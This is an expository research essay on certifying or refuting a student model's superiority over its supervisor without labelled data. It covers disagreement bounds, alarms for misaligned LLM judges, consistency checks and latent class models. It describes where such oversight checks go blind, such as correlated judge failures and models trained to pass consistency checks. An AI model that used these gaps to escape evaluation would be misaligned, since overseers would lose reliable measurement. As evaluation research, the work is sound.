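Unlabelled answers can sometimes show that the student is not better than its supervisor, but they cannot show that it is. When the two disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but even if they agree on every question, their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, used this fact to estimate how well a learning program performed. They trained the program separately on two halves of the labelled data and counted how often the two classifiers differed on unlabelled items. The count gave a minimum for the program's average error, but usually no informative maximum, because both classifiers may make the same mistakes.

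### Too much disagreement

Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy and *d* the disagreement rate. The student can win a disagreement only where the supervisor is wrong, so it wins on at most a share 1 − *a* of all items. If there are more disagreements than that, the supervisor wins the rest. Subtracting the student's losses from its wins gives:

student's lead ≤ (1 − *a*) − (*d* − (1 − *a*)) = 2(1 − *a*) − *d*

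If *d* is greater than 2(1 − *a*), the student must be less accurate than the supervisor. If *d* equals 2(1 − *a*), the student can at best match the supervisor. The rule also holds when there are more than two possible answers. It is a version of a limit that *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) mentions in passing, which is that two models with the same error rate can have a disagreement rate anywhere from zero to twice that error rate.

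In the running example, the student and supervisor disagree on 260 of 1,000 items, so the student is certainly worse if the supervisor's accuracy is above 87%.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Disagreements the student can win | Disagreements it must lose | Student's highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 at most | 60 at least | 94% |
| 87% | 130 at most | 130 at least | 87% |
| 90% | 100 at most | 160 at least | 84% |
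| 95% | 50 at most | 210 at least | 79% |

The supervisor in the example is right on only 80% of the items, so the student could do better by correcting some of its 200 errors. The rule would refute the claim of superiority only if the student differed from the supervisor on at least 400 items, which is unlikely for a student that learned to reproduce the supervisor's labels. The rule is more likely to refute the claim when a student has learned badly from a good supervisor.

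The evaluator needs only a minimum for the supervisor's accuracy, because a more accurate supervisor would leave the student even less room to outperform it. But that minimum usually comes from an earlier test with trusted labels, and it has to allow for sampling error. If the supervisor scored 90% on a test of 200 items, the margin of error is about four points, so its true accuracy could be 86%, which is too low to refute the claim that the student is better.

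Knowing where the supervisor makes its errors can strengthen the rule. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 items are routine and the supervisor is right on 490 of them, but on only 310 of the 500 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. If 200 of the 260 disagreements are on routine items, the student can be right on at most 10 of those and on all 60 of the hard ones. It is then wrong on at least 190 items that the supervisor gets right, so the student's accuracy is at most 68%.

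### The same rule in reverse

A similar argument gives a rule for certifying the student. If the supervisor's accuracy is *a*, the disagreements in which it is right make up at most a share *a* of all items. On yes-or-no items the student is right in every other disagreement, so its accuracy minus the supervisor's is at least *d* − 2*a*. The student is therefore certain to be better if *a* is below *d*/2.

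In the running example, the supervisor would have to be right on less than 13% of the items. Since *d* cannot exceed 100%, the rule can only certify students whose supervisors do worse than chance, with an accuracy below 50%. Such a certificate is of little use. If the supervisor were right on 10% of the items, the student would certainly be better, but it might be right on only 16%. Anyone who knew the supervisor's accuracy could reverse its answers and be right on 90%.

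Even this rule no longer holds when there are three or more possible answers. The student and the supervisor may both be wrong whenever they disagree, and the student is then no more accurate than the supervisor, however poor the supervisor is.

The two rules differ in usefulness because disagreement mainly sets an upper limit on the labellers' accuracy. To refute the student's superiority, an evaluator combines an upper limit on the student's accuracy with a lower limit on the supervisor's, which is often available. Certifying superiority would require a lower limit on the student's accuracy, and disagreement provides one only where a wrong answer from the supervisor proves the student right.

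### Alarms that need no answer key

Even if the evaluator knows neither labeller's accuracy, the labellers' error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. That rate is 26% in the running example, so at least one of the two is right on at most 87% of the items. An evaluator who required 90% from both would know that at least one had fallen short, but not which.

Corrada-Emmanuel has developed this idea into what he calls a logic of unsupervised evaluation. It starts from counts of the labellers' responses and asks which combinations of scores could have produced them. For a single classifier that labels yes-or-no items, the unknowns are the number of items whose true answer is yes, the number of its yeses that are correct, and the number of its noes that are correct. One equation links them to the number of yeses the evaluator sees:

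yeses given = correct yeses + (true noes − correct noes)

The term in brackets is the number of true noes that the classifier labelled yes. Suppose it answers yes to 4 items and no to 6 on a 10-item test, and somebody suggests that 7 of the true answers are yes and that it got 3 yeses and 1 no right. If only one of its noes is right, the other five are on items whose true answer is yes. That leaves only two of the seven true yeses that it could have labelled correctly, so it can't have got 3 right, and the suggestion is impossible. Before any responses are seen, there are 286 possible combinations of the three unknowns. The counts of 4 and 6 reduce these to 35.

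The same method works for several classifiers and for more than two possible answers. The constraints are all linear, so they involve only adding, subtracting and comparing counts, and a computer can search the remaining possibilities.

This makes an alarm possible. The evaluator chooses a threshold, for example that every judge must be right on more than half of the items whose true answer is yes and more than half of those whose true answer is no. A program then checks, for every possible number of yeses in the answer key, whether all the judges could meet the threshold. If no number allows it, the alarm fires. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, stresses that such an alarm has no false positives, so whenever it fires, at least one judge has missed the threshold.

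Comparing only the totals can miss a lot of disagreement. With 1,000 yes-or-no items and a threshold of one half, an alarm based on totals fires only if one judge gives at least 500 more yeses than the other. Two judges who each answer yes 500 times, but on opposite halves of the test, would not set it off. Comparing their answers item by item shows that they disagree on every item, so they cannot both be right more than half the time.

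Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges read two chatbots' responses and choose the first, the second or a tie. The judges were GPT-4 and the combined vote of the benchmark's creators. One judge chose the first response 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose the first 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. According to Corrada-Emmanuel, these totals trigger the alarm at any threshold above 46%.

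That figure is too low. The judges' answers are consistent with a key in which the first response is better 6 times, the second is better 15 times, and 4 comparisons are ties. Under that key, one judge gets 5, 10 and 4 of these right and the other gets 4, 15 and 3, so both are right on at least two thirds of every category. The alarm should therefore fire only for thresholds above two thirds. At any such threshold, the key could contain at most 5 firsts, 14 seconds and 4 ties, because with more of any answer, one of the judges would not have given that answer often enough to meet the threshold. These add up to only 23 of the 25 comparisons, so no key would let both judges meet it.

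The correction matters because both judges were doing badly. Against a majority vote of human experts, one was right on 1 of the 4 comparisons in which the first response was better, and the other was right on 1 of the 7 ties. An alarm set at 50% would not have gone off. The alarm can prove a failure only when no possible answer key would give both judges passing scores, and here one would have given them fairly high scores.

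When the alarm fires, the evaluator does not learn how far below the threshold the worse judge is, or which judge is at fault, since that can change with the assumed answer key. The test itself may be at fault. If some questions have no correct answer, nobody can meet the standard. The human experts who voted on MT-Bench agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from experts' votes should report what accuracy their disagreements allow. For example, two experts who differ on 20% of the items cannot both be more than 90% accurate.

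Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, compare an earlier yes-or-no version of the alarm with a smoke detector, which gives a warning but doesn't explain what is burning. They say that the absence of an alarm proves nothing, since judges that all fail in the same way won't set it off. They advise using enough judges that a few are more likely to fail than all of them. Whether a given number is enough depends on how the judges' errors are related.

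### Contradictions within one model's answers

An evaluator can also find contradictions among a student's own answers without a second labeller. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for models whose individual answers nobody can grade. The evaluator needs questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. For example, Argentina cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the evaluator cannot tell which.

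For yes-or-no answers, contradictions set a minimum error rate. Suppose that a share *c* of the items lies in contradictory pairs and that no item belongs to more than one pair. Each pair contains at least one error, and there are half as many pairs as items in them, so:

error rate ≥ *c*/2

If the student contradicts itself on 100 such pairs among the 1,000 items, *c* is 20% and at least 100 answers are wrong. Its accuracy is then at most 90%, which does not refute the claim that it is better than a supervisor with 80% accuracy. Refuting the claim would take 200 pairs, or 400 items. The threshold, *c* ≥ 2(1 − *a*), is the same as for disagreements with the supervisor.

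The pairs must not overlap, because one wrong answer can contradict ten right ones, producing ten contradictions from a single error. Both questions in each pair must also belong to the set the evaluator cares about. If the second question in each pair is a rewording written for the check, all the errors might be in the rewordings.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess program that rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a board has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change who should win. In 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind, the program's ratings for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a real game, the program recommended a move for Black, then lowered its estimate of Black's chance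 of winning from 68% to zero once Black had played it.

Leela still plays far better than any person, so these contradictions prove that it makes errors but don't refute its superiority. They also became rarer, though slowly, as Leela searched further ahead. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A program that deliberately looked for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. This helps find faults, but an evaluator can't use the resulting count in the formula for *c*, because the positions are no longer a random sample.

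Consistency checks can also work where people dispute the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether suspects should get bail, and then changed their criminal records. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Anyone who accepts that a worse record should never help can call this an error without deciding whether any particular suspect deserved bail.

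### Passing every check

A student that never contradicts itself may still be wrong about nearly everything. Suppose the checks require the same answer to a reworded question and the opposite answer to a negated one. If a student with 90% accuracy passes them all, a second student that reverses every answer also passes, with 10% accuracy. Other checks would expose some students of this kind, but no set of checks rules out a coherent set of false answers unless it includes enough facts to determine the true ones.

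Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested language models on ten checks based on the rules of probability. They point out that a forecaster could pass three of the ten by giving every event a 50% chance. Among the forecasters they tested, those with fewer contradictions generally made more accurate forecasts on questions whose outcomes the researchers knew. The correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error reached 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. But for the check that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%, it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another, where the less consistent forecasters did somewhat better.

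Paleka and colleagues attribute part of this correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. They also tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more accurate by asking it several related questions and adjusting its forecasts until they were consistent. This reduced contradictions of the kind it targeted, but did not reliably reduce other kinds or improve the forecasts. A developer who trains a student to pass consistency checks could therefore lose whatever evidence the checks had provided.

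More recent models show the opposite relationship in at least one setting. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then answer it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after adjusting for the models' scores on a medical exam.

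With only ten models, this is weaker evidence than it may sound. Within any one model, consistency on a medical topic did not predict mistakes on it, and the overall association shrank substantially when the researchers left out one of their twelve tests. A model that tends to approve of its own work would also score well on many of the tests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the correlation Paleka and colleagues found for forecasts holds for other tasks. In both cases, the researchers needed true answers to learn the direction of the correlation.

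*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) claims to establish trust in a judge without any labelled data. The judge labels an item and then produces a similar one. A checking program picks one of two challenges at random, each of which tests whether the two items match on a list of criteria. According to the paper's proof, a judge that does not know the correct labels passes each round with a probability of one in four, so it passes three rounds in a row about 1.6% of the time.

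The proof assumes that the true label follows from the list of criteria and a fixed rule for combining them. If the evaluator has to make up the criteria, as de Wynter acknowledges, the guarantee applies to those criteria and not to the unknown truth. Both challenges also compare the items' criteria without checking the final label, so a judge that applied the criteria correctly but combined them wrongly could pass. The method replaces trusted labels with a trusted definition of the right answer, but an evaluator who had a complete definition and could apply it could grade the student directly.

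## When does agreement among models reveal their accuracy?

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy when labellers make mistakes for unrelated reasons. If two witnesses who have never met both report a green taxi with a broken headlight, there probably was one. Their agreement would count for much less if they had discussed it first. Statisticians have used this idea since at least 1979 to estimate how often people, medical tests and classifiers are wrong, without knowing any true answers.

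### What independent errors would imply

Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy and *b* the student's. Suppose the student is equally likely to be right on an item whether the supervisor is right or wrong. Then both are right on a share *ab* of the items and both are wrong on (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). On yes-or-no items, these are the only two ways they can agree.

Labellers who find the same items hard are both right, and both wrong, more often than this. The covariance of their being correct, *k*, is the amount by which the share of items that both get right exceeds *ab*. For given accuracies, each additional item that both get right means one more that both get wrong, so *k* counts twice:

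agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 2*k*

In the running example, the agreement rate is 74% and the supervisor's accuracy is 80%. If errors are independent, *k* is zero and 0.74 = 0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*), so the student's accuracy is 90%. This assumption narrows the earlier range of 54–94% to a single estimate, which falls quickly if the two labellers share more errors.

| Covariance *k* | Correlation | Errors the two share | Student's accuracy |
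|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 90% |
| 0.015 | 0.11 | 45 | 85% |
| 0.03 | 0.19 | 70 | 80% |
| 0.045 | 0.26 | 95 | 75% |

The correlation is the covariance rescaled so that two equally accurate labellers who are always right on the same items have a correlation of 1. Two independent labellers with 80% accuracy would both be wrong on 40 of the 1,000 items by chance. At a correlation of about 0.19, they would both be wrong on 70, and those 30 extra shared errors are enough to reduce the student's apparent ten-point lead to a tie.

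An evaluator can work out the break-even correlation for any supervisor that does better than chance. Setting *b* equal to *a* in the agreement formula gives 2*k* = 2*a*(1 − *a*) − *d*, where *d* is the disagreement rate. Dividing by 2*a*(1 − *a*) turns the covariance into a correlation:

break-even correlation = 1 − *d* / (2*a*(1 − *a*))

In the running example, the break-even correlation is 1 − 0.26/0.32, or about 0.19. If the student differed from the supervisor on 320 items instead of 260, the break-even correlation would be zero, and even a student with independent errors would only match its supervisor. A student that learned from the supervisor's labels probably shares some of its errors, so the evaluator needs the kind of evidence about the correlation that the next section examines.

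### A third labeller or a second population

The estimate of 90% also relied on knowing the supervisor's accuracy. An evaluator who doesn't know it has to work out two accuracies from one agreement rate. Even with independent errors, 74% agreement fits two labellers who are each right about 85% of the time, or one who is right on 74% of items and another who is always right. It also fits a student with 80% accuracy and a supervisor with 90%, because swapping *a* and *b* leaves the formula unchanged.

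Counting yeses and noes separately gives the evaluator more numbers but also more unknowns. Two labellers can answer an item in four ways: both yes, both no, or one of each in either order. The proportions of these four outcomes add up to 100%, so only three can vary independently. The five unknowns are the share of items whose true answer is yes and each labeller's error rates on true yeses and true noes.

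This problem arose in *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* (2025), which analysed 93 specimens from foot wounds. With only two tests, one that detects microbes' DNA and one that grows the microbes in a dish, the estimates depended on the program's starting values. The researchers set those results aside and relied on a model that included a third test.

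A third labeller helps because three labellers form three pairs. Define a labeller's edge as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a coin-tosser has an edge of 0 and a perfect labeller has an edge of 1. With independent errors, the agreement formula for any pair rearranges to:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = one labeller's edge × the other's edge

Suppose the student, the supervisor and a third labeller have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so their edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The evaluator doesn't know this, but sees that the student agrees with the supervisor on 74% of items and with the third labeller on 66%, and that the supervisor and the third labeller agree on 62%. The formula turns these rates into products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve the student and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only the student's edge, squared:

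student's edge² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The student's edge is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for the supervisor and 70% for the third labeller.

However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Three labellers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often, so the evaluator has to assume that some of the labellers do better than chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes that more than half of them do. Knowing that one particular labeller does better than chance is also enough, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) explains. The third labeller also has to be informative, because if it guessed at random, two of the three products would be zero and the calculation would fail.

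Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second population can replace the third labeller. Two labellers who work on two populations produce six free proportions, and there are six unknowns: four error rates and the share of true yeses in each population. The method requires each labeller's error rates to be the same in both populations and the two shares to differ.

For example, suppose 30% of the true answers are yes in one population and 70% in another. A student that is right on 90% of the true yeses and 90% of the true noes answers yes 34% of the time in the first population and 66% in the second, a rise of 32 points. A supervisor that is right on 80% of each goes from 38% to 62%, a rise of 24 points. The ratio of the two rises is 4 to 3, the same as the ratio of the labellers' edges.

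This ratio shows which labeller is better if both do better than chance and the evaluator gives true yeses and true noes equal weight. The comparison requires constant error rates, which are hard to guarantee if one population contains harder items. The method needs independent errors only to work out the actual accuracies.

Gastwirth and Sinclair used the method to estimate how often American courts reached the wrong verdict. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, describes their analysis of 411 trials from the 1950s in which both the judge and the jury had given a verdict. The two populations were burglary trials and car theft trials. According to the estimates, juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges would have acquitted 1%. Judges would have convicted an estimated 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40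 percentage points. Spencer doubts that the error rates were constant, because the strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial. The judge and jury also heard the same evidence, so a convincing but mistaken witness could have misled both.

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to machine-learning classifiers. When the data do not come from two natural populations, they use a clustering program to create two groups. This makes the method easier to use, but gives no reason to expect equal error rates in both groups. The equations sometimes have no valid solution. Hanada and Futami also warn that the estimates become unstable if the groups have similar shares of true yeses.

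### Larger groups of labellers

Most methods for larger groups build on a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has a hidden true answer and that, for each possible true answer, a labeller has a fixed probability of giving each response. It also assumes that labellers' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. A program usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and estimating each labeller's error rates against it. It then recalculates how likely each answer is to be true, giving more weight to labellers with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The program can stop at estimates that no small change would improve, even though very different ones would fit the responses better.

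Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger avoid this search with a spectral method, which starts from the covariances between the classifiers' answers. If errors are independent, each covariance is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier. Each number is proportional to that classifier's edge, calculated with true yeses and true noes weighted equally. Linear algebra can then recover all the numbers at once, which extends the three-labeller calculation to any larger group. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the items halves the error.

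One test used the estimates to weight the votes of ten classifiers trained to distinguish gamma rays from background events. The weighted vote was about 2% more accurate than one from an earlier spectral method, and both clearly beat a simple majority. The estimates were therefore good enough to improve a vote, but certifying a small lead requires more precision. Each classifier had also learned from its own random sample of 200 examples, which makes independent errors much more likely than when a student learns from its supervisor.

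Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, tried to reproduce the results of a competition in which ten classifiers had judged whether documents were relevant to a search. They scored the classifiers with Dawid and Skene's method and with simpler ones, using only the classifiers' answers. The estimated scores correlated strongly with scores from expert labels on three of four measures. One of the simpler methods randomly chooses one classifier's answer for each document, scores every classifier against the chosen answers, and averages over many repetitions. It typically worked as well as Dawid and Skene's method. Jung and Lease note that an earlier attempt to evaluate search engines without human labels was less reliable for the best systems. That is a concern here, because the evaluator suspects that the student is the best labeller available.

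Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) relax the independence assumption and look for error rates that would account for the observed agreement rates. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) extends this method with logical rules, for example that nothing can be both a city and an animal.

They compared several methods on two tasks without such rules. In one, four classifiers sorted noun phrases into categories. In the other, 11 classifiers used brain scans to identify which of two story passages a person had been reading. The table shows the mean absolute deviation of the estimated error rates from the true ones, in percentage points.

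| Method | Noun phrases | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as the answer key | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Dawid and Skene | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Agreement rates between pairs (2014) | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Logic-based method (2017) | 0.4 | 3.8 |

A method's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on the other. Dawid and Skene's method came close to the best on the brain scans, but on the noun phrases it had the largest errors and was the worst at ranking the classifiers. Trusting the majority worked very well on the noun phrases. An evaluator without true labels could not have known which method to choose. Logical rules helped considerably where they applied. The 2017 method's error was 42% lower than the 2014 method's on one set of noun phrases and 49% lower on another.

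### An independent referee

An evaluator who only wants to know whether the student is better than the supervisor can manage with a weaker assumption. Suppose a third labeller, the referee, has accuracy *v*. Let *k*₁ be the covariance of the student's and the referee's being correct, and *k*₂ the covariance for the supervisor and the referee. The agreement formula gives:

student's agreement with the referee = *bv* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *v*) + 2*k*₁

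supervisor's agreement with the referee = *av* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*) + 2*k*₂

Subtracting the supervisor's rate from the student's leaves:

difference in agreement = (2*v* − 1)(*b* − *a*) + 2(*k*₁ − *k*₂)

The covariance between the student and the supervisor does not appear in this result. If the referee's errors are independent of theirs, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are zero. A referee that does better than chance will then agree more often with the more accurate of the two, however many errors the student and supervisor share.

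The referee can be much less accurate than either the student or the supervisor. Suppose the student in the running example is right on 180 of the 260 disagreements and the supervisor on 80. An independent referee with 60% accuracy would, on average, agree with the student 140 times (60% of the 180 plus 40% of the 80) and with the supervisor 120 times. Its answers to the other 740 items don't affect the comparison.

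If the student and supervisor were equally accurate, the referee would still agree with the student at least 140 times in about 12% of such tests, so this result is not enough for a certificate with a 5% limit. With ten times as many items, the expected split would be 1,400 to 1,200, and equal accuracy would produce a split at least that favorable to the student in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. An evaluator who can justify the assumption about the referee's errors can therefore certify the student by counting the referee's votes, without trusted labels.

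A weak referee needs more items and is more sensitive to shared errors. If the referee is 60% accurate, a student's ten-point lead over its supervisor produces only a two-point difference in agreement. A correlation of about 0.05 between the referee's errors and the student's would produce the same difference if the student and supervisor were both 80% accurate. With a 90% accurate referee, the ten-point lead would produce an eight-point difference, and the correlation would have to be about 0.33 to produce that difference without a lead.

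The evaluator does not need complete independence, because the last term also disappears if *k*₁ equals *k*₂. If *k*₁ is smaller than *k*₂, the referee is biased towards the supervisor, so a student that still agrees with the referee more often than the supervisor does must be more accurate. A doctor who trained alongside a human supervisor might therefore be a suitable referee, since the two doctors probably share more mistakes with each other than with the student. Another language model might be biased towards the student if it learned from much of the same text.

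The best referee makes mistakes for different reasons than the student and supervisor do. If both look for tumours on scans, the referee could be a blood test, because a shadow that looks like a tumour doesn't affect the blood. But small tumours may be hard to see on a scan and release little into the blood, so the errors may still not be fully independent.

The referee result also shows that the three-labeller formula can still compare the student and supervisor correctly when its assumption fails. Suppose the student and supervisor are both right on 80% of items, with a covariance of 0.03, and an independent referee is right on 70%. The formula gives about 85% for the student, 85% for the supervisor and 67% for the referee. All three estimates are wrong, but they correctly show that the student and supervisor are tied.

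### Different models, the same data

If the referee shares errors with the student, the student can appear clearly more accurate than the supervisor when the two are equally accurate. Suppose again that the student and supervisor have 80% accuracy and the referee has 70%, but that only the student and referee share errors, with a covariance of 0.03 and a correlation of about 0.16. The student now agrees with each of the others on 68% of items, and the supervisor and referee agree on 62%. From these rates, the three-labeller formula estimates accuracy at 87% for the student and 74% for each of the other two.

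Three labellers with those accuracies and independent errors would produce exactly the same agreement rates, so we can't tell from the rates which explanation is true. Treating yeses and noes separately doesn't help. Three labellers can answer an item in eight ways, which gives seven free proportions, and Dawid and Skene's model has seven unknowns. Estimating them uses all seven proportions, leaving none to test the assumption of independence. The same is true of two labellers in two populations, where there are six free proportions and six unknowns. Slote and Lee suggest checking independence with a goodness-of-fit test, but the test would have no degrees of freedom in this case.

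Four labellers produce 15 free proportions for nine unknowns, so the model's fit can be checked. Medical researchers, who often lack a gold standard (a method they can treat as correct), have studied how well such checks work. They call Dawid and Skene's approach a latent class model. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that its estimates can be biased if researchers assume the wrong form of dependence between diagnostic tests. With few tests, models with different forms of dependence may also fit the data about equally well, so the fit may not show which one is right. For example, tests might share errors because some patients are harder to diagnose, or because a small group of patients is unusually easy to diagnose.

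Later work largely confirmed the problem. *Latent Class Analysis* (2021), which discusses tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, and that researchers rarely have that many. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) found that standard checks often miss shared errors at the sample sizes typical of medical studies.

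The checks can also point to the wrong labellers. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four diagnostic tests, two of which shared errors on ill patients, and fitted a model that assumed that all four tests' errors were independent. Checks of overall fit detected a poor fit 65 to 74% of the time, depending on the check. But the plot that researchers commonly use to find the dependent pair flagged the right pair only 12% of the time. It flagged the other two tests, whose errors were independent, 65% of the time.

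The plot can flag the wrong pair of tests. In one simulation, all four tests were 90% accurate, so each pair would have agreed on 82% of patients if errors had been independent. Shared errors raised the agreement between two of the tests to 87%. The model fit this by overestimating the accuracy of those two and underestimating that of the other two. It then predicted too little agreement between the other two, so the plot flagged them instead. The plot reliably flagged the right pair in some simulations where the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

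The model's estimates of the share of ill patients whom the dependent tests detected were typically about 9 percentage points too high. Its 95% intervals contained the true share only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to about 5%, because the larger samples narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for finding strongly dependent classifiers without labels. The method can help when a few classifiers in a large group resemble one another, but not when nearly all of them have learned the same mistakes.

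Suppose a textbook is wrong about 10% of the items, and the supervisor and a hundred other labellers all learned from it and depart from it only through their own random slips. The supervisor gives the textbook's answer 85% of the time, so its true accuracy is 78%. The student is right 90% of the time, both on items the textbook gets right and on items it gets wrong, so it gives the textbook's answer 82% of the time.

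The labellers depart from the textbook independently of one another, so their answers fit the independence model perfectly and would pass any check of that model. The model estimates the supervisor's accuracy at 85% and the student's at 82%, although the student is actually 12 points more accurate, because it has measured how often each labeller agrees with the textbook. Adding another hundred labellers who learned from the same book would only make these estimates more precise.

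### Estimates compared with true answers

Spencer describes two studies in which researchers could compare a latent class model's estimates with the truth. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests, and a gold standard showed who had impaired hearing. The model estimated that the tests gave false alarms for 13%, 13% and 31% of people with normal hearing, but the true figures were 40%, 36% and 54%. The model also underestimated how many impaired people each test missed.

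These error rates imply overall accuracies of about 85%, 81% and 80% under the model, but only 63%, 63% and 58% under the gold standard. The model's estimates made the first test more than four points more accurate than the second, but it was actually slightly less accurate. An evaluator who relied on the model to compare two such labellers would have wrongly certified the first as better.

In the other study, 954 graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. The model estimated that the first question missed 2% of the people who had, but university records showed that it missed 26%. Someone who forgets or hides a bad grade will probably do so however the question is worded, and the model cannot distinguish that person from someone who never had a bad grade. The model did correctly identify the second question as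 by far the worst. It estimated that this question missed 45% of the people with bad grades, and the actual figure was 59%.

Spencer extends a 1988 result by Uebersax that explains why nearly all the errors in these studies go in the same direction. The model finds the hidden categories that best account for the labellers' agreement. If the labellers share mistakes, these categories will match their answers better than the truth does, so under fairly general conditions the estimates of the labellers' error rates will be too low.

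Some researchers defend the independence assumption in particular cases. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* (2013) compared ways of identifying a genetic variant and found no convincing evidence of shared errors. The researchers argue that different laboratory methods are unlikely to fail on the same samples. This argument is reasonable when the methods use different chemistry, and it depends more on knowledge of the methods than on the fit of the model. Pepe and Janes, who analysed the hearing data in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), conclude that researchers must justify assumptions about dependence partly from biological knowledge of how the tests produce their results. For a student and its supervisor, the equivalent would be knowing what each learned from and why each makes mistakes.

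Estimates can still be useful when independence is doubtful. Hanada and Futami used Dawid and Skene's model to estimate the error rates of people who labelled photographs as animals or vehicles, and then to correct a measure of an image classifier's calibration. When they adjusted the classifier to match the uncorrected human labels, its calibration appeared to improve, but both the reference labels and the corrected measure showed that it had become worse. This result comes from one data set of fairly easy pictures, and they needed reference labels to know that the correction had worked.

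Albert and Dodd themselves responded to the problem by obtaining a few true answers. Their follow-up, *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), considered studies in which only some patients undergo the gold standard test, perhaps because it is expensive or invasive. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, gold standard results for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the form of dependence they assumed.

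## How often do AI supervisors and students make the same mistakes?

In the running example, the student is better than its supervisor only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.19. Researchers have measured such correlations for many language models on questions with known answers and found values from nearly zero to more than 0.5, depending on the models and the task.

### Measuring shared errors

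Suppose two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 70 | 10 |
| **First model wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Each model is right on 80 questions, and both are right on 70. They choose the same wrong answer on 6 of the 10 questions that both get wrong, so they agree on 76 questions in total.

This raw agreement rate of 76% is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree mainly when both are right. If their errors were independent, two models with 95% accuracy would both be right on about 90% of questions, and two with 50% accuracy on 25%.

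Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, which is 80% here. If *a* and *b* are the two accuracies, independent errors would give:

expected overlap = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Error consistency is the overlap beyond this level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

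error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

An error consistency of 0 means that two models' errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. When the models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation between their errors. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that it can also be read as a copying rate in this case. For example, the expected value is 0.375 if the second model copies the first on 37.5% of questions and is otherwise independent.

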